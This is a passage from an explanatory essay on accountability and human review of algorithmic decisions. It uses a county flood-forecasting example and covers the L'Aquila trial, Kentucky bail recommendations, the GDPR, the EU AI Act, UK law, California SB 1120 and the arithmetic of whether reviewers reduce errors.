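2. **Reword and reorder.** Tell the same story as a duty log, a call from the nursing home and a call from the park, without changing the facts. Swap the order of the two sites. The answer should stay the same.
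3. **Change a fact that matters.** Put the nursing home on a hill, or give the park its own minibuses. The answer should now change if the fact is important enough. A model that always favours the nursing home would pass the previous step but fail this one.
4. **Withhold a key fact.** Leave out whether the nursing home has its own transport, and don't ask what is missing. A good answer asks for the information or explains how the choice depends on it.
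5. **Give a dishonest instruction.** Tell the model to record that the park declined a bus when nobody had offered one, and see whether it refuses.
6. **Compare.** Give the same cases to the officials who would otherwise decide, with the reworded versions a few weeks later so that they are less likely to remember the originals. Put all the answers into a similar style and have a panel rate them without knowing who wrote which. The panel should include people from both sites.

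Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If a model gives the same answer to both versions in all 20 reworded pairs, it could still plausibly change its answer in up to 14% of such pairs. It takes about 60 pairs without a change to bring that upper limit below 5%. The officials won't have time for 60 pairs each, so the county will probably have to pool their results.

Each disagreement is worth reading. If the model changes its answer when a resident tells the story but the officials keep theirs, the county has found a weakness in the model. If the officials' and the model's answers both waver on the choice between the nursing home and the park, the council should debate that choice before the next storm and write down its decision.

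## Deciding who answers for a forecast or decision

Even if a model passed all those tests, nobody could sack it, sue it or vote it out of office. If it sends the buses to the nursing home and people drown in the mobile-home park, their families will want someone to answer for the choice. Many people conclude that an official must make the decision, or at least approve it. Whether they are right depends on what accountability is for, because an organisation can serve some of those purposes without having a person make or approve the decision.

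### The IBM slide

The best-known version of the argument, that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision", is on a slide that apparently comes from a 1979 internal IBM training course. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about the slide's origin. A Twitter user seems to have posted it first, in February 2017, after someone found it among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, but branch offices often produced material that nobody archived, so the slide may well be genuine. It is still weak evidence of what IBM as a company believed.

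The slide's conclusion follows only if whoever or whatever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations don't usually work like that. A minister answers to parliament for decisions by officials she has never met, and a water company answers for a sluice gate that opens automatically. The slide does support a weaker rule, that nobody should let a computer make a decision unless some person or organisation will answer for it.

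In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley thinks the slide's premise is wrong. He thinks people who share it mean that nobody can punish a computer socially, and that punishment is only a clumsy way of getting better behaviour. Engineers can watch a machine constantly and reprogram it when it goes wrong, which would be monstrous to do to a person. When a Waymo driverless taxi ran over a cat in San Francisco, people knew which company to complain to, whereas a hit-and-run driver often gets away before anyone can read the number plate.

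This is a good reply if the people who can correct the machine want to, or if someone can force them. A county that rents an AI forecaster can't retrain it and has to rely on the supplier to do it. People also want more from accountability than better behaviour, which Masley treats as its whole purpose.

### What accountability is for

One purpose of holding someone accountable is to deter carelessness. An emergency manager who could lose her job has a reason to check that the harbour gauge is working before she trusts a forecast. This justifies keeping her in the decision only if care at that stage can change the result. Much of the care has to be taken earlier, when people choose the model, test it and decide what data to give it. The county can hold a senior official accountable for that work and write penalties for the supplier into the contract.

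People also want an explanation. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives the example of a financial adviser who turns down a loan. The applicant can ask why and, if the answer is bad, complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. Someone has to be available to give the reasons, but that person need not have made the decision. A clerk can tell a resident that the forecast was 4% and the council's threshold was 5%, which is clearer than most explanations of an official's hunch.

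The forecast itself is harder to explain. A reader commenting on Masley's essay objects that an AI's explanation of its answer may be a plausible story unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. The reader grants that people also partly reconstruct their reasons. The county should therefore add the model's evidence to its record of each storm, and rely on that record more than on later explanations from the manager or the model.

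Compensation doesn't require an official on duty. The manager couldn't pay for $60 million of harm from a flood, but the county, the supplier or their insurers might be able to. They can also pay when nobody did anything wrong. Who must pay depends partly on the law.

Blaming someone requires more. It is fair only if they knew, or should have known, what might go wrong and could have done something about it. The manager sometimes meets that condition, and so does an official who bought a model without testing it. If the county adds an approver who doesn't meet it, the public will have someone to blame, but blaming that person would be unfair.

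Finally, accountability can help an organisation learn. The organisation needs a record of what everyone knew and someone with the power to change the model, the threshold or the instructions. Blame can make learning harder, because people who expect punishment have a reason to leave things out of the record.

### Gaps in responsibility, and people who fill them unfairly

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control or predict what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so Matthias argued that neither can fairly be blamed. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmer did not choose the target, the officer who sent it could not control its choice,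 and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can take responsibility for the killing, so using these weapons would be unethical.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine. A man who releases a tiger in a park can't excuse himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because he knew that when he opened the cage. The reply is strong when a county buys an untested model, but weaker when the county tested a good model for years, set a sensible threshold, and people still drowned after a 4% forecast. In that case there may be no blame to assign, since a careful human forecaster would also say 4% before some floods, and most people would call that bad luck. The county could still explain what happened, compensate those harmed and learn from the flood.

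Carelessness can also go unnoticed when, by luck, it harms no one. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues mention a drunk driver who happens to get home safely, and ask how to judge a badly designed forecasting procedure that puts people at risk without harming them. If accountability is meant to deter carelessness, the official who bought the untested model should answer for it even in a year without floods.

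Sometimes many people each make a small mistake. When the first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because of a software fault, the inquiry board recommended spreading responsibility across several parts of the launcher's development. That may have been accurate, but if everyone is slightly responsible, it might be that nobody feels obliged to answer. It is best to prevent this before anything goes wrong, by deciding who will answer for which part.

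The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem, in which one person gets too much blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person closest to a machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the machine's reputation and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to take over, stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

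Requiring the manager to sign every forecast could put her in the same position. Her signature would make her look responsible for the 4%, even though she can't check it independently. If human approval is meant to make blame fair, requiring it from someone with no control over the forecast defeats that purpose.

### Whether accountability improves judgement

Some people want an official to answer for decisions because they expect accountability to make her think harder. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock later summed up the conclusion in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), saying that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

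According to Tetlock, people become more self-critical if they expect, before deciding, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and if they are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. The review adds that the audience should be well informed and care about accuracy. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards its view. Those who can no longer change a decision focus on justifying it and become more rigid.

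*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probabilities, and others in which it made them more averse to risk or more likely to keep putting money into a losing venture. Hall (2015) mentions a study that linked accountability to more stereotyping by age. These findings come mostly from laboratories, and Tetlock warns that politics is much messier. Still, they suggest that the county should tell the manager before the storm season that a respected outsider will examine a sample of her decisions, including some that turned out well. If the county instead waits until people have drowned and then calls her in to justify herself, she is more likely to become defensive.

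An organisation also has to choose whether people answer for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers give the arguments on both sides for intelligence analysts. Outcome accountability can unfairly punish an analyst for a shock that nobody could have foreseen, and it may lead people to cheat. At the food company Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so some changed the timing of shipments to produce a rise. An analyst could similarly improve her accuracy score by choosing easy questions. But process accountability can become a ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous.

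*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks but not on complex ones, which are closer to forecasting world events.

Tetlock's research team compared the two in the fourth year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. The experiment had 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group answered only for accuracy and saw their scores as questions resolved. Another group got a monthly process score. Half of that score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and opening news stories, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. A third group answered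 for both equally. The team measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| What the forecasters answered for | Score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The last row is the least reliable. The team recruited those forecasters separately, through press coverage of the tournament, and gave them no feedback, so they may have done badly for reasons other than a lack of accountability. Their lack of training probably wasn't the cause, because training made no significant difference in a separate comparison among people who answered for accuracy (0.28 with training and 0.27 without).

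The difference between people who answered for accuracy and those who answered for process is better evidence, because the team assigned those groups at random. The difference was about 0.018 for individuals, which was smaller than for the groups' average forecasts. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on the early questions, but those who answered for accuracy did better later, presumably because they had learned from their results. People who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in every group, so the methods were not the problem.

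Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew. When readers viewed reasons written by the process group, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. About 85% of readers' changes were improvements, whichever group had written the reasons.

The tournament's results were very useful to learn from because it had more than 130 clear questions in ten months. An emergency manager may face only ten serious storms a year. If the true chance of a flood is 4% in each storm, the chance of at least one flood in a year is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. A county that disciplined its forecaster whenever a flood followed a 4% forecast would therefore discipline even a perfect forecaster in about one year out of three. The county should judge the AI and its supplier on accuracy over many questions, including frequent questions about water levels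 chosen by someone other than the supplier. After a single storm, it should check whether the manager passed on what she knew, applied the threshold and recorded her reasons.

### How a recommendation changed judges' decisions

Accountability can also change a decision by making one kind of mistake worse for the official than another. The public can see a bail judge's mistake when someone she released commits a crime, but not when she jails someone needlessly. That gives her a reason to be harsh, even if she thinks the risk is low.

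Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened in Kentucky when judges got some cover for lenient decisions. They already received a rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for people rated low or moderate. The ratings themselves stayed the same. In the three months or so before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges allowed release without money bail in only 32% of those, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

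The rating came from a points score. A defendant with 13 points was moderate risk and one with 14 was high risk, so judges could now receive different recommendations for two very similar people. Albright compared how decisions changed on each side of that line. She also had to account for the law requiring judges to consider the ratings, which some might previously have ignored. She estimated that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law, by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changed but the recommendation didn't. After adjusting for the rest, she found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

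Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low risk, so new information probably doesn't explain the rise. Albright attributes it to judges expecting less blame for a mistake. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

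That is plausible, but we can't tell the judges' motives from their decisions. Some judges may have read the law as a statement of how much risk the public would accept, and followed it out of respect for the legislature. Either way, whoever writes a recommendation takes over some of the responsibility for what officials do with it. A threshold set by the council would protect a manager who keeps people at home at 4%. It would also protect her if she followed a recommendation she had good reason to think was wrong, so the county should make her answer for ignoring new facts.

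### The L'Aquila trial

The most famous attempt to punish people over a forecast followed an earthquake that killed more than 300 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had worried residents for months. On 31 March the government's committee on serious risks met there to assess the danger. The head of Italy's Civil Protection Department had described the meeting as a media operation to calm people, in a telephone call that prosecutors later submitted to the court.

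Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the experts said nobody could predict whether a strong earthquake was coming, that one like the disaster of 1703 was unlikely, and that a series of small tremors does not necessarily lead to a large one. The most reassuring statement came from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who told the press that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. According to Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction*, this claim is not in the minutes, and seismologists, including one of his co-defendants, later criticised it as unfounded. The article says he made the remark at a press conference after the meeting, but Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that he recorded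 it shortly before. If Nature is right, nothing the experts said at the meeting can have prompted it.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. The court sentenced each of them to six years and awarded €7.8 million to the city and the families of 29 victims. According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, which examines the judge's almost 1,000 pages of reasons, he convicted the seven for assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring people without good grounds. Many scientists believed that the experts were going to prison for failing to predict an earthquake, but the judge accepted that nobody could have predicted it. The experts had no good grounds for reassurance because they couldn't predict the absence of an earthquake either.

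He also needed to show that the reassurance had caused deaths, so he heard from relatives about what each victim had done during earlier tremors. He concluded that some victims, who usually took precautions, had stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake because of the committee's message. He did not hold the defendants responsible for other deaths, such as that of an elderly woman whose roof fell too quickly for her to escape.

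An appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The appeal judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* dates the ruling to 20 November 2015.

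The final result seems fairer than the first. De Bernardinis controlled his own words, whereas most of the experts had said reasonable things in the meeting. One of the convicted men was there only to accompany his boss, according to Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*. But the prosecutor had a point when he told Eos, an Earth science news magazine, that holding De Bernardinis and his department solely responsible for public communication was "simplistic". The experts could have corrected the "no danger" claim in public. Scotti's quotations from the minutes include "extremely unlikely" but no probability, which left officials free to present the advice as a promise.

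Nobody had made the experts' task clear either. The law gave their committee the job of "prediction", which could mean predicting earthquakes or assessing the risk from them. The law's wording changed in May 2012, during the trial, and Scotti thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction.

A county that punishes forecasters only for floods they called unlikely will get exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster loses his job if a flood follows a forecast below 5%. If he honestly reports 4%, he has a 4% chance of being sacked, but he can avoid that risk by reporting 6%. The county evacuates at 6%, so over 25 such storms it would spend $75 million on evacuations to prevent $60 million of harm from the one flood it should expect. Its evacuation threshold was meant to avoid that kind of loss. Punishment makes more sense for inventing data, hiding a known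 fault or claiming a certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

### Who owns what

Before the storm season, the county can write down who will answer for each part of the process. A workable version might look like this:

| Part | Owner | What the owner answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Head of the emergency department | Whether the forecasts cover the places and harms that matter, including the mobile-home park |
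| The model | The official who chose it, with the supplier bound by contract | Testing it, scoring it, checking its data and approving updates |
| The threshold | The elected council | How it weighed deaths, lost wages and false alarms |
| The action | The emergency manager on duty | Passing on new facts, applying the threshold, recording any departure from it and informing the public |
| The appeal | A panel that includes none of the people above | Hearing complaints, awarding payments and ordering changes |

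Each row should have a named person, or a named body with a chair, and a deputy. The owner needs the power to change the part they answer for. If the manager can't depart from the threshold, she shouldn't answer for the result of applying it. If the system sends evacuation alerts automatically, whoever authorised it to do so owns that action. If the manager describes a 4% chance as "no danger", the model's owner should be free to correct her in public.

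The county can check the list by imagining some failures. If water reaches the mobile-home park and nobody had asked for a forecast there, the head of the emergency department answers for it. If an update made the model read the harbour gauge in feet instead of metres, the official who approved the update answers, and the county may have a claim against the supplier. If the manager heard about the jammed floodgate and told nobody, she answers. If the 4% was a good forecast and everyone followed the rules, but the district still flooded, the council should explain why it chose 5% and help the victims, without looking for a culprit.

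Appeals have to suit the decision. A defendant can challenge a bail decision while he is in jail, and a quick hearing can get him out. Nobody can hold a hearing on an evacuation while the water is rising, so residents need a telephone number for reporting urgent facts to the manager during the storm, and a hearing afterwards. That hearing should be open to people who lost wages in a needless evacuation as well as to people who were flooded.

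## What the law requires of human review

A county can choose to give residents a hearing, but the law sometimes requires a person to be involved, though rarely in a flood forecast. The best-known example, European data protection law, covers decisions about individuals that use their personal data, and a forecast of a 4% chance of flooding in a district uses none. If the emergency manager worked in Europe, she could let software order the evacuation without breaking that law, although other laws may reserve such orders for a named official.

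The legal position is different when flooded families apply for relief payments. Suppose software estimates the chance that each application is fraudulent, and the county refuses those above a threshold. Each refusal is a decision about a person that has serious consequences for them, and both EU and UK law regulate how far the county can automate it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision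 and ask for a human to intervene.

An organisation might try to avoid these requirements by having a clerk turn each bad score into a refusal and calling the clerk the decision-maker. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. The company disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

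The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that, in those circumstances, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

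Having a bank clerk sign every refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. As with the Durham police and their reoffending tool, clerks may often agree with the score simply because it is good. But the court's reasoning rests on how strongly the outcome depends on the score. People have more reason to follow a more accurate score, so it is more likely to count as a decision. That seems defensible, because a person who is scored wrongly needs an explanation, however rare such errors are. A county that believes its clerks really decide should keep records of when and why they depart from the score.

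Article 22 doesn't specify what the reviewer must know. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, so the text may have changed since.

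### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer, but its main duties don't apply yet. These duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The Act also lists eligibility for public benefits and the dispatch of emergency services, so the duties could apply to the county's fraud score and perhaps to software that allocates rescue buses.

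The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Its *Article 26* requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also requires the developer to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that focusing on developers does too little about bias caused by design and working conditions. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen but can't stop a county from giving one clerk 300 files a day.

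Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so an official who supervises many cases and can intervene may be enough. However, when software identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

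A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by their own EU safety rules. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A county that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore have until 2030, while a private lender that starts using a credit score that month might never have to comply if it doesn't change the design significantly.

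Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also gives people affected by such systems a right to an explanation of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The new timetable postpones Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX but depends on Chapter III's definition of high-risk systems, so lawyers could argue about whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

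### The UK's change of approach

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own copy of the GDPR, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that copy with new rules, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought them into force on 5 February 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Data protection and electronic privacy reform* (2026) summarises the change as a move from "can't, unless…" to "can, so long as…".

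An organisation in the UK can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel rule for law enforcement, counts a decision as significant only if it adversely affects the person, so it would cover an automated decision to detain a suspect but not normally one to release them.

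A decision escapes these rules if it involves "meaningful human involvement", which the law doesn't define, though ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers a test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the result;
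- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

Human review has to happen in every case and before the decision takes effect, so spot checks don't count. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. A council that carefully debates its fraud threshold has made an important moral choice, but in the ICO's view this doesn't amount to human involvement in the refusals that follow. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules, so if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a till applies the rule, it treats the decision as the shop's.

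The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the regulator looked at recruitment, most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager clicked the button. In one example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections fully automated, even though the manager could see every answer. A recruiter who weighs each candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding does count as meaningfully involved. One job can therefore involve human decisions about the successful applicants and automated decisions about the rest.

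Suppose 250 people apply for a job and reading each application properly takes six minutes. Involving a person meaningfully in every case takes 25 hours. If the employer instead automates 200 rejections and 20 of those applicants ask for a review, the reviews take two hours. UK law allows either approach. The second takes much less time, but it protects only applicants who know they can ask for a review and do so. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* adds that these reviews can't be a token gesture either.

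The test isn't settled law. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (August 2026) reported that the guidance was still a draft and that a statutory code would follow. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more legal weight than ordinary guidance.

### Insurance denials in the United States

Some US states let only certain professionals make certain decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If an insurer uses AI in its reviews, the software can't rely solely on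 data about groups of patients.

Lawsuits over predicted length of care helped prompt such laws. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that compares patients with past ones to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company used the tool's predictions to stop paying for nursing-home care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

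The families also alleged that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If both figures applied to 10,000 denials, there would be 20 appeals, at least 18 of them successful, and 9,980 unchallenged denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% probably overstates the error rate. But if even a tenth of the unchallenged denials were wrong, 998 people would have been wrongly denied coverage. A right to human review on request would not have helped them, which is a good argument for requiring a clinician to review a claim before the insurer denies it.

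In February 2025 a federal judge let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He dismissed most of their other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. His ruling didn't settle whether the allegations were true.

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the federal government. Federal law displaces most state regulation of these plans, so a law like SB 1120 would probably not have protected the patients. But federal rules similarly require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The Medicare agency told insurers in 2024 that software may help predict a length of stay, but that the prediction alone can't justify ending care. State insurance laws also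 don't apply to most plans that employers fund themselves.

President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's SB 1120 stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it. Insurers in the state should check whether either has done so before they change their procedures.

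### Where a nominal reviewer would pass

| | EU GDPR | EU AI Act | UK since February 2026 | California SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A high-risk system, mostly from December 2027 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
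| What the reviewer must know | Not specified | The system's limits, its output and the danger of automation bias | The system's logic and limits, and the data behind the decision (draft guidance) | The clinical issue and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Can the reviewer reverse the result? | Not stated, but contesting it would otherwise be pointless | Yes | Yes (draft guidance) | Yes, because the clinician decides |
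| What the affected person can demand | Information about the logic; usually human review and a chance to contest | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Information, a chance to respond, human review and a chance to contest | Reasons for a denial and an independent medical review |

Suppose a clerk has forty seconds for each relief application. She sees the fraud score, a warning about automation bias and a button that reverses the refusal. She almost never presses the button.

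The software might well satisfy Article 14, which requires that she be able to override it but doesn't require her to do so. Article 26 is a bigger obstacle for the county, because forty seconds hardly counts as the "necessary support" it requires, although the Act sets no minimum time. Under the SCHUFA judgment, her approval doesn't stop the decisions from counting as automated if refusals nearly always follow the score. The ICO's draft test would treat the refusals as automated unless she considered the facts behind each one. In the UK this wouldn't make them unlawful, but the county would have to give applicants the safeguards. In the EU it would also need one of the exceptions, most likely a law that authorises such decisions.

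Requiring the reviewer to be a licensed doctor doesn't solve the problem either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system that grouped them for rejection, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor working at that speed couldn't comply with SB 1120, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. If the doctor spent two minutes on each claim, it would be much harder to tell whether the review complied. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 goes a little further by requiring the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Even so, a regulator usually has to infer what the doctor thought from time logs and notes. Reviewers could also satisfy these rules without catching many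 errors.

### Liability when software causes harm

Review rules apply before or soon after a decision, while liability rules determine who pays if software injures someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer under the directive without proving carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

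A defect in an AI model could be very difficult to prove, so the directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

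A flood after a well-founded 4% forecast doesn't show that the model was defective. An update that made the model read the harbour gauge in feet instead of metres probably would make it defective. If the manufacturer controlled that update, it can't avoid liability by showing that the product was sound when sold. A county that substantially modifies a model before using it can itself become liable as the manufacturer.

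The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover a refused loan or relief payment by itself, so someone who has only lost money needs another kind of claim, such as one for breach of data protection law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove that a careless user or developer of AI had caused harm, so claims that the county itself was at fault still depend on national law.

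Adding a human reviewer doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective forecast and the manager's failure to notice the error both contribute to a death, the family can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the county. The manufacturer could still argue that its instructions required a human check and that the product was safe when used that way. That argument is weak if the manufacturer could have foreseen that officials would have no time to check.

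## Designing human review that can correct the machine

A reviewer with plenty of time can still make a system worse. If the machine is usually right, reversing even a small share of its good recommendations can do more harm than she prevents by catching its errors.

### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose a county's fraud software recommends refusing 1,000 applications for flood relief, and 50 of those refusals would be wrong. A clerk reviews all 1,000 recommended refusals. She catches 30% of the wrong ones, so 15 eligible families get their money. She also reverses 3% of the 950 correct refusals, which adds about 28 payments to people who weren't entitled to them. Her review raises the total number of errors from 50 to about 63.

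There are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one, so the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. She reverses 30% of wrong refusals and 3% of correct ones, which makes her only 10 times as likely. To break even, she would have to reverse 57% of the wrong refusals, or only about 1.6% of the correct ones.

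In general, if a share e of the recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer reverses a share c of the wrong ones and r of the correct ones, she reduces errors when

c / r > (1 − e) / e.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Ratio the reviewer must beat |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |

The more accurate the software, the better a reviewer has to be to improve on its decisions. In Michigan, 93% of the unreviewed fraud accusations were wrong, so a clerk who reversed half of them at random would have improved the results, though switching the system off would have improved them more.

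These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the council decides that refusing an honest family is twice as bad as paying a false claim, the ratio to beat halves to 9.5 to 1, and the clerk's work becomes barely worthwhile. The county therefore needs to know her two rates and how the council weighs the two mistakes.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers usually take the reviewer's ability for granted when they write oversight rules. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make bad algorithms look safe, so agencies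 adopt systems they should have rejected.

Under most policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, officials should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and weigh everything relevant to the case. Green argues that many officials can already override algorithms but tend to do it badly, as most of the bail judges did. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

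He also notes that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

His example of false reassurance comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but the system would have been a bad purchase even if they had been careful.

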